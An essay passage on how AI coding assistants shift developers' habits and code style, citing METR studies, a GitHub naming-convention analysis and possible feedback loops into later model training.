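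Refusals to work without AI may reflect dependence on it or a sensible preference. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR paid $50 an hour, so the extra 18 hours would have earned this developer $900. Turning that down is reasonable for an experienced programmer who can earn more elsewhere or has better things to do. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial, and it thinks the lower rate contributed to the refusals.

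Another participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. That sounds more like a habit, since people who are used to taxis can still walk, though they may be less fit. Dependence here would mean that developers can no longer do, or can no longer bear to do, work they used to manage alone. To test for that, which METR didn't do, it would have needed to measure developers' unaided work before they adopted AI and again later, and compare the change with that of similar developers who hadn't adopted it.

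The first trial shows that speed isn't the only reason people keep using an assistant. After it ended, 69% of the developers continued with Cursor, although AI had slowed the group down on average. Some said that working with AI took less effort. Choosing an easier but slower way to work can be sensible, but it also means less practice at working without AI. A developer can therefore both prefer AI and grow more dependent on it, and a refusal to work without it is good evidence only of the preference.

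Some participants also told METR that they now chose tasks that suited agents. This is the most direct sign that users' habits shift towards tasks the tool does well, although it comes from conversations with a few developers. Such a shift also makes reports of large speed-ups hard to interpret. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that might have taken days by hand. The speed-up is very large, but without AI the researcher might never have built the dashboard.

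A METR survey asked 349 technical workers how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they created. According to Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling*, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they were probably unusually interested in AI.

The same problem affects METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which estimated that seven METR staff did their Claude Code tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have by hand. It treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the real benefit. Some of the higher savings may have come from running several agents at once, another habit that makes sense only with such tools.

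### Is published code drifting towards models' style?

If users pick up habits from their assistants, those habits may appear in the code they publish. In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined about a million source files from 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to scientific papers. The share of Python function names written in snake_case (lowercase words joined by underscores, as in scale_vector) rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Function names also became longer, and single-letter variable names rarer. Code written by language models tends to have the same features.

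Some of these trends began before language models were in wide use. Python's official style guide recommends snake_case for function names, so teachers and automatic style checkers encourage it too. Xu and colleagues took their examples of human style from programming contests before 2020, where people write in a hurry. That probably makes models' style look more distinctive than it would next to ordinary professional code. In C and C++, fewer naming habits changed clearly over time.

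If models did cause the rise, they may have written more of the code, or people may have started to imitate them. Xu and colleagues suggest that models gradually push human developers towards the models' style, but they didn't measure how much of the code models had written.

A small calculation shows why that matters. Suppose people kept using snake_case for 40.7% of function names, while models used it for 95%. If models wrote 17% of the functions in 2025, the overall share would be:

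0.83 × 40.7% + 0.17 × 95% ≈ 49.9%

That would account for the entire rise without any imitation. The share of model-written code in these repositories is unknown. METR mentions that Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub in early 2026. If models had written only 4% of the functions, they would account for about 2 of the 9 points. But that figure covers only one agent, and authorship records usually don't show which code other assistants completed.

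Researchers would have to look for imitation in code that people write with the assistant switched off. Editor logs that distinguish typed names from inserted ones would also help, since a developer who presses Tab has only accepted a suggested name. One who types scale_vector after months of seeing such names in suggestions may have picked up the style.

Models also copy people's style from code in the context window. Xu and colleagues scored how similar models' solutions were to a person's solution of the same problem, from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1's Python solutions scored 0.25 when the model received only the problem and 0.50 when it also received the person's code to revise. A revision keeps some of the original, but agents working in an existing project also start from existing code. Any drift towards models' style is therefore likely to be faster in new projects, where there is little human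 code to follow.

### How changed users affect later models

When users change their habits, they leave different records, and vendors may train later models on those records and on public code. Those models then influence the next group of users. The evidence is much stronger for some steps in this loop than for others.

| Link in the loop | Evidence | Measured or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants change how people work | Chen and Stratton found longer reviews and more revisions after firms adopted agents | Measured |
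| New habits change the interaction data | Experienced Claude Code users approved fewer individual steps and interrupted more | Measured for different users, but not over time for the same ones |
| Agents produce more public code | Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity more than doubled after late 2025 | Measured |
| People imitate models' style | Naming habits in public code moved towards those of models | Inferred |
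| Vendors train on interaction data | Cursor and GitHub say they do | Reported by vendors, mostly without amounts |
| Users' new habits change later models | Cursor's tests show that training on live use changes a model, but not what users' new habits contribute | Inferred |

How far such a loop could go depends heavily on whether people imitate models. Suppose people use snake_case for 40% of function names, models write a quarter of all new code, and each new model uses snake_case 20 percentage points more often than the code it trained on. The first model uses it 60% of the time, which brings the average for new code to 45%. A second model trained on that code uses it 65% of the time, but the average rises only to about 46%. With later models, the average levels off just below 47%, because people still write most of the code in their old style.

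If people instead adopt the latest average as their own style, the average rises 5 points with each new model, from 45% to 50% to 55%, until snake_case is almost universal. Real training would slow this down, since models also train on older code and vendors select and filter their data. For naming, the result would be harmless and perhaps even welcome. The same calculation would apply to a bad habit, such as hiding error messages, if models favoured it and people copied it.

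When users shift from approving every step to interrupting, they could give vendors fewer but more useful signals. A vendor can learn little from a user's decisions if 97% of them are approvals. The Decoder reports that the most common reason people interrupted Claude, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Acceptance and silence remain noisy signals. The gain in usefulness is an inference, because no vendor has published a comparison of models trained on the two kinds of record.

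The data also comes mostly from people who keep using the assistant, since someone who quits after a bad week contributes only that week's sessions, while a satisfied user may contribute for years. A vendor that trains on live sessions will therefore tend to adapt its model to the users it already suits. If those users' success rate then rises, they may seem to have become more skilled, when part of the improvement comes from the model adapting to them.

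Programmers are posting fewer questions and answers in public. Sergeyuk and colleagues cite a 2023 study by del Rio-Chanona and others, which found that new posts on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 a month within six months of ChatGPT's release. A developer who would once have asked on the site why torch.norm produces a warning can now ask an assistant. The answer may be just as good, but it stays in a private session, where other programmers can't find it and at most a few companies can train on it.
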